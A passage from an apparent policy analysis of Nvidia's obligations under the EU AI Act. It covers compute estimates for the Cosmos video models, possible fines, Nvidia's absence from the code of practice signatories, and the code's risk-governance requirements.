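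The Cosmos video models could matter more for Nvidia's position than any recent Nemotron. Nvidia's January 2025 paper on the first Cosmos models reports using 10,000 H100 processors for three months. At 40% of their top speed, those processors would have performed about 3 × 10²⁵ operations across the whole family. If a single model accounted for more than about a third of that, it too would be above the EU threshold. The Commission's guidelines treat large models that generate video from text as general-purpose. The total is below California's threshold, but later generations of Cosmos may have used more.

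The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Nvidia, that would be almost $4 billion, based on its revenue for the year to January 2025.

Nvidia had not signed the EU's code of practice when the Commission listed the signatories in August 2025. The list included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Nvidia could still sign. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets the same legal duties.

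Signing the code would oblige Nvidia to answer most of the questions that its tiered approval process leaves open. For models with systemic risk, signatories must decide who oversees the risks, who is responsible for managing them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. The code suggests a board committee for oversight and an internal audit function for assurance. Nvidia would also have to give these people enough authority and resources. For an open model, that has to include the authority to stop the release of the weights.
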